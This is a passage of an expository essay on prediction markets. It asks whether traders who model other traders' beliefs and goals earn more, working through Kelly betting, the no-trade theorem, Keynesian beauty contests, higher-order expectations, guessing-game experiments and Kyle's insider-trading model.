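# Traders who model other traders, and whether prediction markets select for them

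## What it means for a trader to model other traders

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so people can read the price as a probability. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), a contract that pays a dollar and costs 40 cents implies a 40 percent chance. Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006) describes an early example, the Iowa Electronic Markets, which academics at the University of Iowa opened in 1988 to give students practice in trading. In October 2004, a contract there on John Kerry winning the US presidency cost 39 cents. Prediction markets have since grown much larger. Traders on the two leading platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, exchanged $53 billion in July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading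 volume doubled between May and July* (2026), and they traded far more on sports than on any other topic.

A trader in such a market can profit from knowing more about the event than the price reflects, and also from knowing what other traders will do. If markets reward knowledge of other traders, wealth should shift towards traders who model them, and a market made up of predictors would come to contain models of agents. This doesn't follow if markets reward only knowledge of the event.

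Economists usually sort market participants by what they know. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modeled a market with an insider, noise traders and market makers, and Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz adapted the model to prediction markets in a chapter of a book edited by Hahn and Tetlock. An informed trader, such as Kyle's insider, has private evidence about what a contract is worth. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites the case of an Army service member who traded on classified intelligence in a Polymarket contract about Nicolás Maduro. A noise trader's orders carry no such information; people place them for fun, out of overconfidence, or to offset some other risk. A market maker, which may be a person or a program, quotes prices and takes the other side of trades.

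A market maker loses money to informed traders and has to earn it back from everyone else through the gap between its buying and selling prices. Too many informed traders widen the gap, drive off noise traders and can kill the market. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, has shown interest in prediction markets, but Semafor's *The digital casinos need pit bosses* predicts that it will stay away if it thinks insiders are on the other side.

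### Price models, behaviour models and goal models

A trader's model of what will happen in the market can be more or less explicit about the people in it.

A price model forecasts prices from past prices and other public data, without representing any trader. A program that buys after every two-cent rise is a crude example. Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz, who reviewed the Iowa markets for Hahn and Tetlock, found a handful of robots trading there in the 2004 election, some of which appeared to follow price movements.

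A behaviour model predicts what traders will do from what they have done, without attributing beliefs or goals to them. Zitzewitz, whose comments to Fortune appear in UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*, says some of Kalshi's institutional traders exploit retail customers' mistakes, such as overestimating the chance of unlikely outcomes. A firm can do this with a rule like "retail customers overpay for contracts under ten cents", even if it doesn't know why they overpay.

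A goal model forecasts what a trader will do by ascribing beliefs and goals to the trader. During the 1996 Republican primaries, Pat Buchanan's website listed trading on the Iowa markets as one way supporters could "help Pat". Anyone who read that page could suppose that some buyers wanted a high Buchanan price and believed it would win him votes. The reader could then predict that these buyers would pay more than his prospects justified and would probably stop once he was out of the race, even if no earlier trade had shown either habit. Such goals are hard to confirm, however. Berg and Rietz traced one four-cent rise largely to a single trader, who spent $348 on Buchanan contracts and took in $98 by selling some of them later that day. A second rise came from several new traders, and Berg and Rietz could not tell whether they were manipulating the price, making beginners' errors or reacting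 to early exit polls.

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". A separate dispute is whether a trader ever needs this ability or can always do as well with a good enough model of how others behave.

Modelling agents doesn't by itself make a trader an agent, with beliefs and goals of its own. A file that listed the betting habits of every customer on Kalshi would be a rich model of agents, and a program could trade on it by looking up one line at a time, without having any goals. A market could therefore fill with programs that model agents but aren't agents themselves. Someone who thinks that trading profits produce agents has to show that the profitable strategies require more than a model of other traders, such as planning towards an end.

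### The baseline: only the price matters

In the simplest case, a trader can ignore the other traders. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes this case for traders who follow the Kelly rule, which sizes each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. A trader that assigns the event probability q and faces a lower price p stakes (q − p)/(1 − p) of its wealth. Its wealth multiplies by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. When q is below p, the trader bets against the event, and the same two factors apply.

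Suppose the true chance is 0.6, the price is 0.5, and the trader has the chance right. It stakes a fifth of its wealth, which becomes 1.2 times as large if the event happens and 0.8 times as large if it doesn't. The expected growth of the logarithm of wealth is

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

a round. That sounds small, but over 100 such bets it typically multiplies a fortune by about 7.5.

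A trader can be on the right side of the price and still lose money if its belief is not accurate enough. A trader who believes 0.7 in the same situation also bets on the event, but it bets too much, and its wealth shrinks by about 0.002 a round. The Kullback–Leibler formula is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. By that measure, a trader's expected growth equals the distance from the true chance to the price minus the distance from the true chance to the trader's belief, so the trader gains when its belief is closer to the truth than the price is.

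The calculation doesn't depend on why the price is 0.5, so the right bet is the same however the price arose. In the model of Beygelzimer and colleagues, the price is the average of all traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Half the money might belong to traders who believe the probability is 0.4 and half to traders who believe it is 0.6, or everyone might believe it is 0.5. A market maker might also have picked 0.5 because it is a round number.

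The result assumes that the trader is too small to move the price and holds the contract to resolution, meaning until the outcome is known. A trader who plans to resell earlier must also consider the future price. Most importantly, the result assumes that the trader's belief is fixed before it enters the market. Beygelzimer and colleagues explicitly assume that their bettors do not use the price to infer other people's information.

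### Who set the price

That last restriction is the first one to drop, because if other traders have evidence about the event, the price is evidence too. How good that evidence is depends on who set the price.

Beygelzimer and colleagues give a formula for how far a trader should defer to the price. If a trader's evidence is worth t independent observations of the event, and it thinks the evidence behind the price is worth t′, it should give its own estimate a weight of t/(t + t′) and the price the rest. Suppose the trader estimates 0.6 from ten observations and the price is 0.5. If informed traders with ninety observations between them set that price, the trader's own estimate gets a weight of one tenth, its belief falls to 0.51, and its stake drops from 20 percent of its wealth to 2 percent. If noise traders set the price, t′ is zero and the trader should stay at 0.6. If the sensible belief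 in each case is the true chance, the expected log growth per round is as follows.

| | Trader bets on 0.60 | Trader bets on 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Informed traders set the price | −0.016 | +0.0002 |
| Noise traders set the price | +0.020 | +0.004 |

Trading against an informed price is a worse mistake than deferring to a price that is only noise. A trader who defers to noise gives up about four fifths of its growth but still makes money. One who trades against an informed price typically loses about 80 percent of its wealth in 100 rounds, even though its evidence is real and it has reasoned correctly from that evidence alone.

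A small minority of traders apparently sets prices on Polymarket. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, reports from a study of 1.7 million accounts that about 3 percent of them profit persistently and are responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. Their profits come from the losses of the majority. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86 percent male and half of them were under 30, yet traders' political preferences did not bias prices in the markets they studied, which they attribute to traders motivated by profit. Whether such traders can set prices depends partly on a market's rules. On PredictIt in 2016, where no one could put more than $850 into a contract, they could not, and positions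 followed party registration more closely.

Traders have less reason to defer to the price in a thin market than in a busy one. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites research in which randomly placed trades on Manifold, a play-money site, moved prices for weeks. Prices moved further in markets with fewer traders and less volume.

A trader can use all of this without modeling any other trader. To estimate t′, it needs to know how often contracts at a given price and volume have paid off, and a price model can include this public information. But the record may not explain why traders lose money. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) documents losses by people who buy low-priced contracts on Polymarket, but its data are not enough to determine whether these buyers misjudge small chances, enjoy the bet, or lose to sellers who know more. The average loss may be all that matters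 to someone deciding whether to sell such contracts too, but who is selling matters a good deal to someone with a private reason to buy one.

### When everybody reasons this way

Suppose all the traders consider what the others know. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) begin by asking whether a grain trader should speculate on a private crop report he receives halfway through the season. Their no-trade theorem says that, under certain assumptions, he can't profit from the report because no one will take the other side of the trade.

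The assumptions are strong. No trader likes risk for its own sake. Before the private news arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that could benefit them all, so nobody still needs to trade for insurance or cash. They may disagree about how likely the event is, but they agree on how likely any given piece of news would be if the event were going to happen, and how likely it would be if it weren't. When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these assumptions, private news cannot produce a trade that anyone strictly prefers to doing nothing, and traders who strictly dislike risk do not trade at all. The only remaining motive to trade is the hope of a good bet, and the other party's willingness to accept is evidence that the bet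 is a bad one.

Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a one-dollar bet at even odds between two people, here called the backer and the opponent. The backer wins if the event happens, and the opponent wins if it doesn't. One of five signals occurs, and each person can only narrow down which one.

| Signal | Chance of signal and event | Chance of signal and no event | Backer knows | Opponent knows |
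|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If the signal is 3, the backer knows only that it is 3 or 4 and puts the event's probability at two thirds. The opponent knows only that it is 2 or 3 and puts it at one third. Both accept the bet, although the event has an even chance and they can't both be right to expect a gain. Thinking one step about the other person doesn't help them here. The backer works out that the opponent would accept whether the signal was 3 or 4, and so learns nothing from the acceptance.

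If both traders carry this reasoning further, neither has a reason to bet. The opponent would refuse at signal 1, so a backer who knows "1 or 2" and finds a taker can conclude that the signal is 2. The event fails three times in four at that signal, so the backer should refuse too. By symmetry, the opponent should refuse on "4 or 5". A backer who knows "3 or 4" and finds a taker can then conclude that the signal is 3. The bet has an expected value of zero there, so even a slight dislike of risk is enough reason to turn it down.

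Under the same probabilities, a bettor can profit by seeing this before the other person does. Two naive bettors bet at signals 2, 3 and 4, and over many rounds they break even. A backer who has learned to refuse on "1 or 2" avoids the losses at signal 2, keeps the gains at signal 4, and makes an average of ten cents per bet offered against a naive opponent. Once the opponent learns to refuse on "4 or 5", the only bets left are at signal 3 and that profit disappears. The backer could learn to refuse on "1 or 2" from a tally of past bets, without any insight into the opponent's mind, because three quarters of the bets accepted on "1 or 2" would have lost.

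But people trade all the time. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in Hahn and Tetlock, conclude that a prediction market needs uninformed orders to function, because if every trader is rational and cares only about expected returns, the theorem applies and trading breaks down. The assumption about common knowledge also seems doubtful in practice, since 89 percent of the Iowa traders who answered a survey in 2004 thought they were better informed than the others.

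*More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) makes the more basic objection that the theorem assumes traders can already calculate the equilibrium price, and so skips the question of how prices form. This seems right as a criticism of the theorem as an account of markets, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about the bet. The two bettors have no market price to calculate, and each still does better by asking why the other accepted.

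The theorem also doesn't imply that traders must study one another. Milgrom and Stokey show that, if markets were open before the news and reopen after it, the change in prices reveals so much that each trader's own signal adds nothing. A trader can read that change without knowing anything about the others' wealth, tastes or prior opinions. So even when we assume that everyone reasons about everyone else without limit, a model of prices is enough to draw the right conclusion about the event.

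### Market selection and its costs

Individual traders may never work any of this out. Market selection is the process by which wealth, and with it influence on prices, moves to traders whose strategies earn more, and it can operate on traders who learn nothing. Blume and Easley (2006) analyse such traders in *The Market Organism*. Suppose two Kelly bettors start with equal wealth and bet each round on an event whose true chance is 0.6. One always believes the chance is 0.6 and the other always believes it is 0.5, so the price starts at 0.55. After 100 rounds the better forecaster typically has about 7.5 times as much money as the other, and the price is near 0.59. Neither trader's beliefs have changed, but wealth has shifted between them exactly as probability shifts between two hypotheses under Bayes' rule.

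Selection can only favor traders who are already in the market, so in this setting the price ends up no more accurate than the best-informed trader's beliefs. Blume and Easley show that a trader's survival depends on its patience, meaning how much of its wealth it reinvests, as well as on the accuracy of its beliefs. In the example, the better forecaster loses its whole advantage if it spends 2 percent more of its wealth each round than its rival does. Spending on research reduces wealth just as consumption does, so the better forecast is worth at most 2 percent of the trader's wealth each round. A fixed research cost takes a smaller share of a rich trader's wealth than of a poor trader's, which gives richer traders an edge.

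Selection can also fail outright when markets are incomplete, meaning that traders cannot insure against every possible outcome. Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that, other things equal, selection favours accurate learners in complete markets but may not in incomplete ones. Caps on stakes, like PredictIt's, must also weaken selection, since winners cannot turn their winnings into larger positions. And prices can't become perfect if information costs money, because no one would pay for it unless some mispricing remained, a point that *ForesightFlow* (2026) takes from the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz.

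When a trader seems to gain by modelling others, we can ask what earns the profit, what kind of model is enough to earn it, and whether selection still favours that model once its cost is deducted.

Suppose the trader with the estimate of 0.6 can't tell whether informed traders or noise traders set the price of 0.5, and thinks both equally likely. Its best compromise is a belief of 0.555, which earns about 0.006 a round. If it could always tell the two cases apart, it would earn about 0.010 on average, because it would know when to hold back. A record of past prices and outcomes might be enough to tell it that, and so might a theory of the other traders' minds, but neither is worth having if it costs more than about 0.4 percent of the trader's wealth each round.

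Real traders pay for an advantage. Mint's *Why almost everyone loses—except a few sharks—on prediction markets*, which carries a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes professionals who buy streams of data, and one, Michael Boss, who revises his quotes on Kalshi 30 times a second. The Journal found that 0.1 percent of Polymarket accounts take 67 percent of the profits. It is harder to establish what those accounts are good at. Jia and Sun (2026) warn in *Beyond Profit Rankings* that past profits do not reliably separate skill from arbitrage or luck, partly because one piece of news can decide many bets at once. In their simulations, when a test ignored such links between events, between 12.5 and 39.4 percent of the traders it identified as skilled had no skill.

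## Buying in order to resell: markets as beauty contests

A contract pays a dollar if a candidate wins. The evidence puts the candidate's chance at 60 percent, and the contract costs 50 cents. A trader who can hold it to resolution should buy, for an expected gain of 10 cents. A second trader agrees about the candidate but must close every position by tomorrow night, and expects a misleading poll in the morning to push the price down to 42. This trader should sell at 50 today, buy back at 42 tomorrow and keep the 8 cents. (Someone who owns no contracts can do the same by buying the opposite contract, which pays if the candidate loses, at 50 and selling it at 58.)

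Both trades are sound, and both traders profit from the same person's mistake. Suppose the second trader sells a contract to the first for 50 cents, then buys one back for 42 from somebody who believes the poll. The first trader gains 10 cents by paying 50 for a contract worth 60, the second gains 8, and the person who believed the poll loses 18 by selling a contract worth 60 for 42.

The second trader's profit depends on whether the poll comes out and how other people react to it, not on the candidate's real chance. If the price fell to 42, the profit would be 8 cents even if that chance were 90 percent. If the price rose to 60 instead, the trader would lose 10 cents, so with these two outcomes, selling is profitable on average only when the chance of the fall is above 10/18, or about 56 percent. Patient traders can use the same forecast to buy at a lower price. If the first trader waits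 a day and pays 42, the expected gain rises from 10 cents to 18.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes pointed out that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you think is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the entrant whose choice came closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. Picking your own favourites is a poor strategy, and so is picking the faces most people find prettiest, because the other entrants are also trying to guess what everyone else will pick. Keynes thought investors had reached the "third degree", where they guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, and that some went further.

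One large difference between the newspaper contest and a prediction market is that the entries alone decide the contest, while an outside event eventually decides whether a contract pays. The last holder therefore has to care about the event, the trader who sells to them has to care what they will think of it, and so on back to today. It isn't obvious whether this chain brings today's price back to what the evidence supports.

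Keynes also considered the objection that patient investors should win in the long run. He replied that long-term forecasting is harder and riskier than guessing what the crowd will do, and that an investor who ignores short-term price moves needs larger reserves and can't borrow as much. In the opening example, a trader who buys at 50 with 5 cents of savings and 45 cents of borrowed money owes more than the contract would sell for once the price falls to 42. The lender may then force a sale before the candidate wins, in which case market selection would have removed a trader who was right about the event. Keynes based his argument on his observation of the stock exchanges of his day and had no figures on which investors survived.

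### Paying for the right to resell

Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, count investors as speculating when they put a higher price on a stock they can sell later than on the same stock with no chance of ever selling it.

In their example, a stock pays a dividend of one dollar or nothing each period, and a dollar next period is worth 75 cents now. Two groups of investors see the same dividends but disagree about the chance of the next one. The first group puts it at 1/2 after a period without a dividend and 1/3 after a period with one. The second group thinks dividends come in runs, and puts it at 1/3 after a period without a dividend and 3/4 after a period with one. Investors never revise these beliefs and are indifferent to risk. Each group has enough money to buy every share, and nobody can sell shares they don't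 own.

| Last period | Worth to first group if held for ever | Worth to second group if held for ever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dividend | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| Dividend | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 |

(Harrison and Kreps print the last price as 2.04, but the fraction they derive, 27/13, comes to 2.08.)

The second group values the stock more highly in both rows, at 1.45 after a period without a dividend and 1.91 after a dividend. If those were the prices, the first group would buy after a period without a dividend, wait for the next dividend, and sell to the second group, which would take the dividend as a sign of good times. That plan makes the stock worth 1.75 to the first group, so the price after a period without a dividend can't stay at 1.45. Once it reaches 1.75, the second group can plan to sell at that price, which makes the stock worth 2.03 to it after a dividend. Each price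 increase raises the other price until they settle at 1.85 and 2.08, both higher than anyone thinks the dividends are worth.

A first-group investor who buys at 1.85 is relying on the second group's beliefs, but only needs to know that the stock sells for 2.08 after a dividend, which past prices would show. The investor still has to forecast the dividends correctly, as well as the resale price. If the second group's probabilities are the true ones, a share bought at 1.85 and sold one period later brings in an average of only 1.69 in present value.

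Harrison and Kreps assume that all investors know what the price will be in every contingency, an assumption they call heroic. Without it, they suggest, investors would have to study prices and trading volume to discover what others know and how they will react. They think this might lead to a "legitimate" theory of technical analysis, which is trading on price models.

The ban on selling shares one doesn't own also matters because it keeps pessimists from pushing the price down. Bacchetta and van Wincoop (2008), in *Higher Order Expectations in Asset Pricing*, note that in models of this type the price returns to its fundamental value when the ban is lifted. Harrison and Kreps thought speculation would continue without the ban but be harder to see. In a prediction market a pessimist can buy the opposite contract, so this particular premium should be small.

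### Forecasting the forecasts of others

In Harrison and Kreps's model, all investors receive the same news. If each investor also has private information, tomorrow's price depends on what the others have learned, which depends in part on what they have inferred from prices. Townsend (1983), in *Forecasting the Forecasts of Others*, studied this problem among firms. Each firm sells in its own local market and has to install capital before it knows next period's demand. Demand has a lasting part common to all markets and a temporary local part, but the firm sees only their sum. Prices in other markets would help it separate the two, but those prices depend on how much capital the firms there installed, and therefore on those firms' forecasts. Firms in each market therefore need to estimate what firms in other markets are forecasting, while those firms are trying to do the same.

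Townsend's firms take as given a statistical rule for how the average forecast responds to past shocks, and use it to interpret prices, instead of climbing this ladder step by step. The market is in equilibrium when firms that all rely on the rule produce average forecasts that follow it. To find such a rule, Townsend started with an arbitrary one, worked out each firm's best forecast, averaged the forecasts to get a new rule, and repeated the process. Ten repetitions fixed the numbers to eight decimal places. A firm in this equilibrium responds correctly to other firms' beliefs about other firms' beliefs, but it only has to represent how the average forecast behaves.

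Chahrour and Jurado (2024), in *Revisiting the Forecasts of Others*, found that the regress has no effect in some versions of the model. If firms see the economy-wide average price exactly, they can work out average demand from its history, and each firm invests just as it would if all of them had pooled their information. In Townsend's version, firms see the average price with some error. Chahrour and Jurado prove that no finite list of variables then describes the equilibrium exactly, so a price model of any practical size can only approximate it. The approximation may still be good. When they replaced the noisy price with a noisy reading of demand, which a finite model can handle, output and prices in their numerical example hardly changed, though they warn that this result is for one model and one set of parameters.

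### Why the price leans towards public news

*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) returns to traders and works out which way the regress pushes the price. A contract that pays one cent for each percentage point of a candidate's vote illustrates the reasoning. Suppose the candidate will get 60 percent, but a public poll shows 40. Each trader also has a private estimate, which is right on average and as reliable as the poll. A trader's best estimate is then halfway between the poll and the private estimate. Across many traders the private errors cancel out, so the average of these best estimates is 50.

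Suppose each trader now has to guess the average estimate. A trader whose private figure is 70 estimates the vote at 55, and so expects other people's private figures to centre on 55 and their estimates to average 47.5, halfway between the poll's 40 and 55. By the same reasoning, a trader whose private figure is 50 estimates the vote at 45 and guesses an average of 42.5. Across all traders, the guesses average 45, although the actual average estimate is 50. Traders give the poll more weight in these guesses because everybody has seen it, which makes it a better guide to other people's estimates than any private figure.

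In general, let θ be the true value, y the public signal, and α and β the precision of the public and private signals, where precision is one divided by the variance. Writing Ē for an average expectation, the result of taking it k times is

Ēᵏ(θ) = [1 − (β/(α + β))ᵏ] y + (β/(α + β))ᵏ θ.

When the two signals are equally precise, the weights are as follows.

| Times taken | Weight on the public signal | Result in the example |
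|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 45 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 42.5 |

With more repetitions the result goes all the way to the poll's 40.

One person's expectations can't behave like this. If you expect to estimate 50 tomorrow, you should estimate 50 today, a principle called the law of iterated expectations. It fails for the average of many people because each of them starts from different information. (A logical inductor, an idealised market in logical sentences, has no such gap: its prices do match its expected future prices.)

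These repeated averages get into the price when traders sell before the contract pays. In the model of Allen and colleagues, each trader buys on one date and sells on the next. A trader i who buys on the last trading date, T, will receive the final value θ, and demands

(τ / Var(θ)) × (Eᵢ(θ) − p_T)

contracts, where p_T is the price and τ is the trader's tolerance for risk. Total demand has to equal the supply s_T, which varies at random. Adding up the demands gives

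p_T = Ē_T(θ) − (Var(θ)/τ) s_T.

Someone who buys one date earlier will receive p_T and has no direct interest in θ. The same steps therefore make the earlier price equal to the average expectation of p_T, less a supply term of its own. Nobody can predict s_T, whose expected value is zero, so it drops out:

p_{T−1} = Ē_{T−1}Ē_T(θ) − (Var(p_T)/τ) s_{T−1}.

The price is now an average expectation of an average expectation, and each earlier date adds another average expectation. In the vote-share example, the price would average 42.5 two dates before the last, 45 one date before the last, and 50 on the last date, while the traders' average estimate stayed at 50.

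Those exact figures hold only if traders learn nothing from prices, a limit the model approaches as traders become extremely averse to risk. Less cautious traders bet more on their private figures, so prices carry more information and the poll gets less weight. But averaged over many runs with the same true value, the price on every date before the last is still further from the truth than the traders' average estimate, and it approaches the truth slowly. In a single run, random supply also moves the price, and traders can't tell how much of the movement it caused.

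The effect depends most on short horizons. Allen and colleagues also solved a version with two trading dates in which the same traders stay until the end. When random supply is very noisy, the expected price in that version is the same on both dates, so the example would give 50 and 50 where short-lived traders give 45 and 50. The effect also requires risk aversion and random supply. Traders who didn't mind risk would bet heavily enough for the price to reveal the true value, and without random supply the price would reveal it even if traders were risk-averse. A trader who might or might not have to sell early falls somewhere between the two versions. That seems the natural case for someone holding a contract on an election a year away.

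Bacchetta and van Wincoop found that the resulting gap between price and fundamental value can be large. They also showed that the many layers of expectation reduce to one, so the gap depends on how far traders misjudge the average private signal. Economists can solve such models without mentioning beliefs about beliefs. They guess an equation for the price, work out how the model's investors would trade if they relied on it, and adjust the equation until those trades produce the price it predicts.

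### One step ahead of the crowd

The traders in these models reason perfectly, unlike real people. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel turned Keynes's contest into a game with numbers. Each student in a group of 15 to 18 chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to a given fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks. The fraction was 1/2 for some groups and 2/3 for others, and each group kept the same fraction for all four rounds.

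Economists often describe the choices using level-k reasoning. Level-0 players don't think about the others and pick at random, so they average 50. If the fraction is 2/3, a level-1 player assumes the others are level 0 and picks 33, a level-2 player assumes they are level 1 and picks 22, and higher levels pick lower numbers. The only equilibrium, where nobody would want to change their number after seeing everyone else's, is for everyone to choose 0, but Nagel's students started far from it.

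| Fraction | Average first-round choice | That fraction of the average | Level 1 | Level 2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 0 |

In both games the average player was near level 1 and the winning number was near level 2. A player who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 in the second game would have missed by more than 24 and lost to anyone who chose a number from 1 to 48. Five steps of reasoning lead to a choice of about 7, which would also have lost to a player who took two steps. In a large group the best choice is always one step beyond the average player, so reasoning further than that hurts a player's chances until the others catch up. The others did begin to catch up, and choices fell towards 0 over successive rounds.

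In *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best Response in Experimental "p-Beauty Contests"* (1998), Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt had 277 students play longer games, of ten rounds, in groups of three or seven. In some games the students aimed at 0.7 or 0.9 times the average. In others they chose from 100 to 200 and aimed at 1.1 or 1.3 times the average, which moves the equilibrium to 200. Choices again started far from equilibrium and moved towards it, and the groups of seven came closer than the groups of three. Students who had already played one kind of game started no closer to equilibrium in the other kind than newcomers did, but they converged faster. They seem to have learned to follow the numbers more than to reason about the other players.

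Traders don't have to guess as precisely as players of these games, where only the closest guess wins the prize. A trader who sells before a fall makes money even if the price falls only half as far as expected.

### Does a reseller need a goal model?

In all these cases profit depends on what other people expect, but a reseller can succeed without working out what those people believe and want. The reseller earns the difference between two prices, so any two models that forecast the same prices lead to the same trades and the same profit. In the opening example, a record of past polls might show that the price usually drops eight cents after a poll as bad as the one expected tomorrow. A trader can act on that without knowing who sells or why.

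The guessing game works the same way. Level-k reasoning is a goal model, since it treats each player as wanting to win and having a belief about the others. But a player who had only read Nagel's first-round averages could choose 24 or 25 in a new group and expect to come close. From the second round on, the player could base each choice on the group's own earlier results.

A record of past choices is less help when the situation changes. Nagel also ran sessions in which the target was 4/3 of the average. Someone who knew only the results for 1/2 and 2/3, and expected people to keep choosing as before, would have predicted typical choices in the twenties or thirties. Assuming that players wanted to win and would think one step ahead would have led to a prediction of 67, and the median choice was 66. A record covering many fractions might have shown the same pattern, so the advantage of modeling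 players' goals is that it requires fewer examples. That could matter in the first prediction market on a kind of event.

Traders can also make a record obsolete by trading on it. If enough of them sell ahead of bad polls, the price falls before the poll comes out and the eight-cent fall afterward disappears. Market selection also shrinks the fall, since people who believe misleading polls lose money each time. A trader who asks what others will do with the same record may anticipate this, while one who refits a price model every week will find out a little later, after some losses.

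The value of the earlier warning depends on how often traders' habits change. Suppose a price model makes 8 cents on nine trades out of ten and loses 10 cents on the tenth because habits have changed. It averages 6.2 cents a trade. A goal model that detected every such case and stayed out of it would average 7.2 cents, counting skipped trades as zero, so selection would favour it only if it cost less than one extra cent per trade to run.

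## Informed traders, market makers and those who read their orders

Large orders push the price up, and other people can learn from them. An insider with a lot of money to invest therefore can't buy as freely as a trader who is too small to move the price. Kyle modelled how much such an insider should buy and how the price should respond.

### One round of Kyle's model

Suppose the true value of a share, v, has a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σ_v. The insider knows v and orders x shares, where a negative number means a sale. The noise traders together order u shares, where u is independent of v and has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_u. The market maker sees only the total, y = x + u, and fills every order at one price. Competition keeps the market maker's expected profit at zero, so the price equals the expected value of the share given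 y.

Suppose the market maker raises the price by λ for each share ordered, so that the price is p₀ + λy. Noise orders average zero, so the insider expects to pay p₀ + λx and to make a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx) × x.

*Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) goes through the next step. Profit is highest when

x = (v − p₀)/(2λ),

an order that on average moves the price halfway to the true value.

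The market maker faces the opposite problem. If the insider orders β shares for each unit of mispricing, so that x = β(v − p₀), the best estimate of v comes from a linear regression of value on order flow. The slope of that regression is

λ = Cov(v, y)/Var(y) = βσ_v²/(β²σ_v² + σ_u²).

In equilibrium each rule is the best reply to the other. Putting β = 1/(2λ) into the second equation gives

β = σ_u/σ_v and λ = σ_v/(2σ_u).

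The insider's expected profit, before it learns v, is σ_vσ_u/2, as *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts* (2024) also derives.

With a value spread σ_v of 10 and noise σ_u of 100 shares, the insider buys 10 shares per unit of mispricing. Each share ordered moves the price by 0.05, and the insider's expected profit is 500. If the share is worth 20 more than p₀, the insider buys 200 shares, pays 10 above p₀ on average and makes 2,000. Buying 100 or 300 shares would make 1,500.

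The noise traders lose the 500 that the insider gains, and the market maker breaks even. The noise hides the insider's orders, so if it doubled, the insider's expected profit would double too.

### What each side has to know

The market maker can set λ using only a record of past order flow and what the shares turned out to be worth, without knowing that an insider exists. Suppose it starts with λ = 0.10, twice the equilibrium figure. The insider responds by ordering 5 shares per unit of mispricing, and a regression on the resulting data gives a slope of 0.04. As the market maker adopts each new slope as λ and the insider adjusts to it, the next two regressions give 0.049 and 0.050.

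*Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* (2023) defines an equilibrium in which the market maker assumes a strategy for the insider and is correct. That strategy is only a rule that turns values into orders, so the assumption is a behaviour model. The definition also gives the market maker no objective, only a rule for setting prices. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (2020) turns the same pricing problem into a measure of error from which a program acting as market maker can learn.

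The insider has even less to learn about other people. It needs to know v and its own effect on the price, λ, which it can estimate by comparing its past orders with the prices it paid. Noise orders typically shift the price by 5, as much as an order of 100 shares does, so the insider learns little from a single trade. After a hundred orders of that size, it would know λ to within about 10 percent. An estimate 10 percent too high reduces its profit by less than 1 percent.

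As in the guessing games, knowing what the other side wants helps when conditions change. Suppose an advertising campaign doubles the noise to 200 shares, and the market maker knows this. If it assumes that the insider will keep ordering 10 shares per unit of mispricing, it cuts λ to 0.02. An insider who wants profit will then order 25 shares per unit, and the market maker will lose an average of 450 a round until it fits the regression again. With a goal model, it could have foreseen the larger orders, set λ at 0.025 and broken even, saving about 450 a round before the first refit but very little after that.

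### Trading on other people's orders

Kyle's market maker studies order flow to avoid losing money. Other traders study it for profit. Clark-Joseph (2012), in *Exploratory Trading*, examined 32 days of trading in 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, using records that identify the account behind every order. Thirty high-frequency traders, whose programs react within milliseconds, took part in 47 percent of the trading. Eight of them made money on their aggressive orders and did better than ordinary traders at the same times of day. (An aggressive order trades at once against an offer already waiting in the order book, the list of unfilled offers to buy and sell.)

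These eight traders needed the price to move about $6.40 per contract in their favour to cover their costs. On their aggressive orders, the favourable move averaged $7.65, against $3.19 for traders who weren't high-frequency. Yet all eight lost money on their smallest orders. On orders of ten contracts or fewer, the move averaged about $3.50. Such orders made up 55 percent of their aggressive orders but only 3 percent of the volume.

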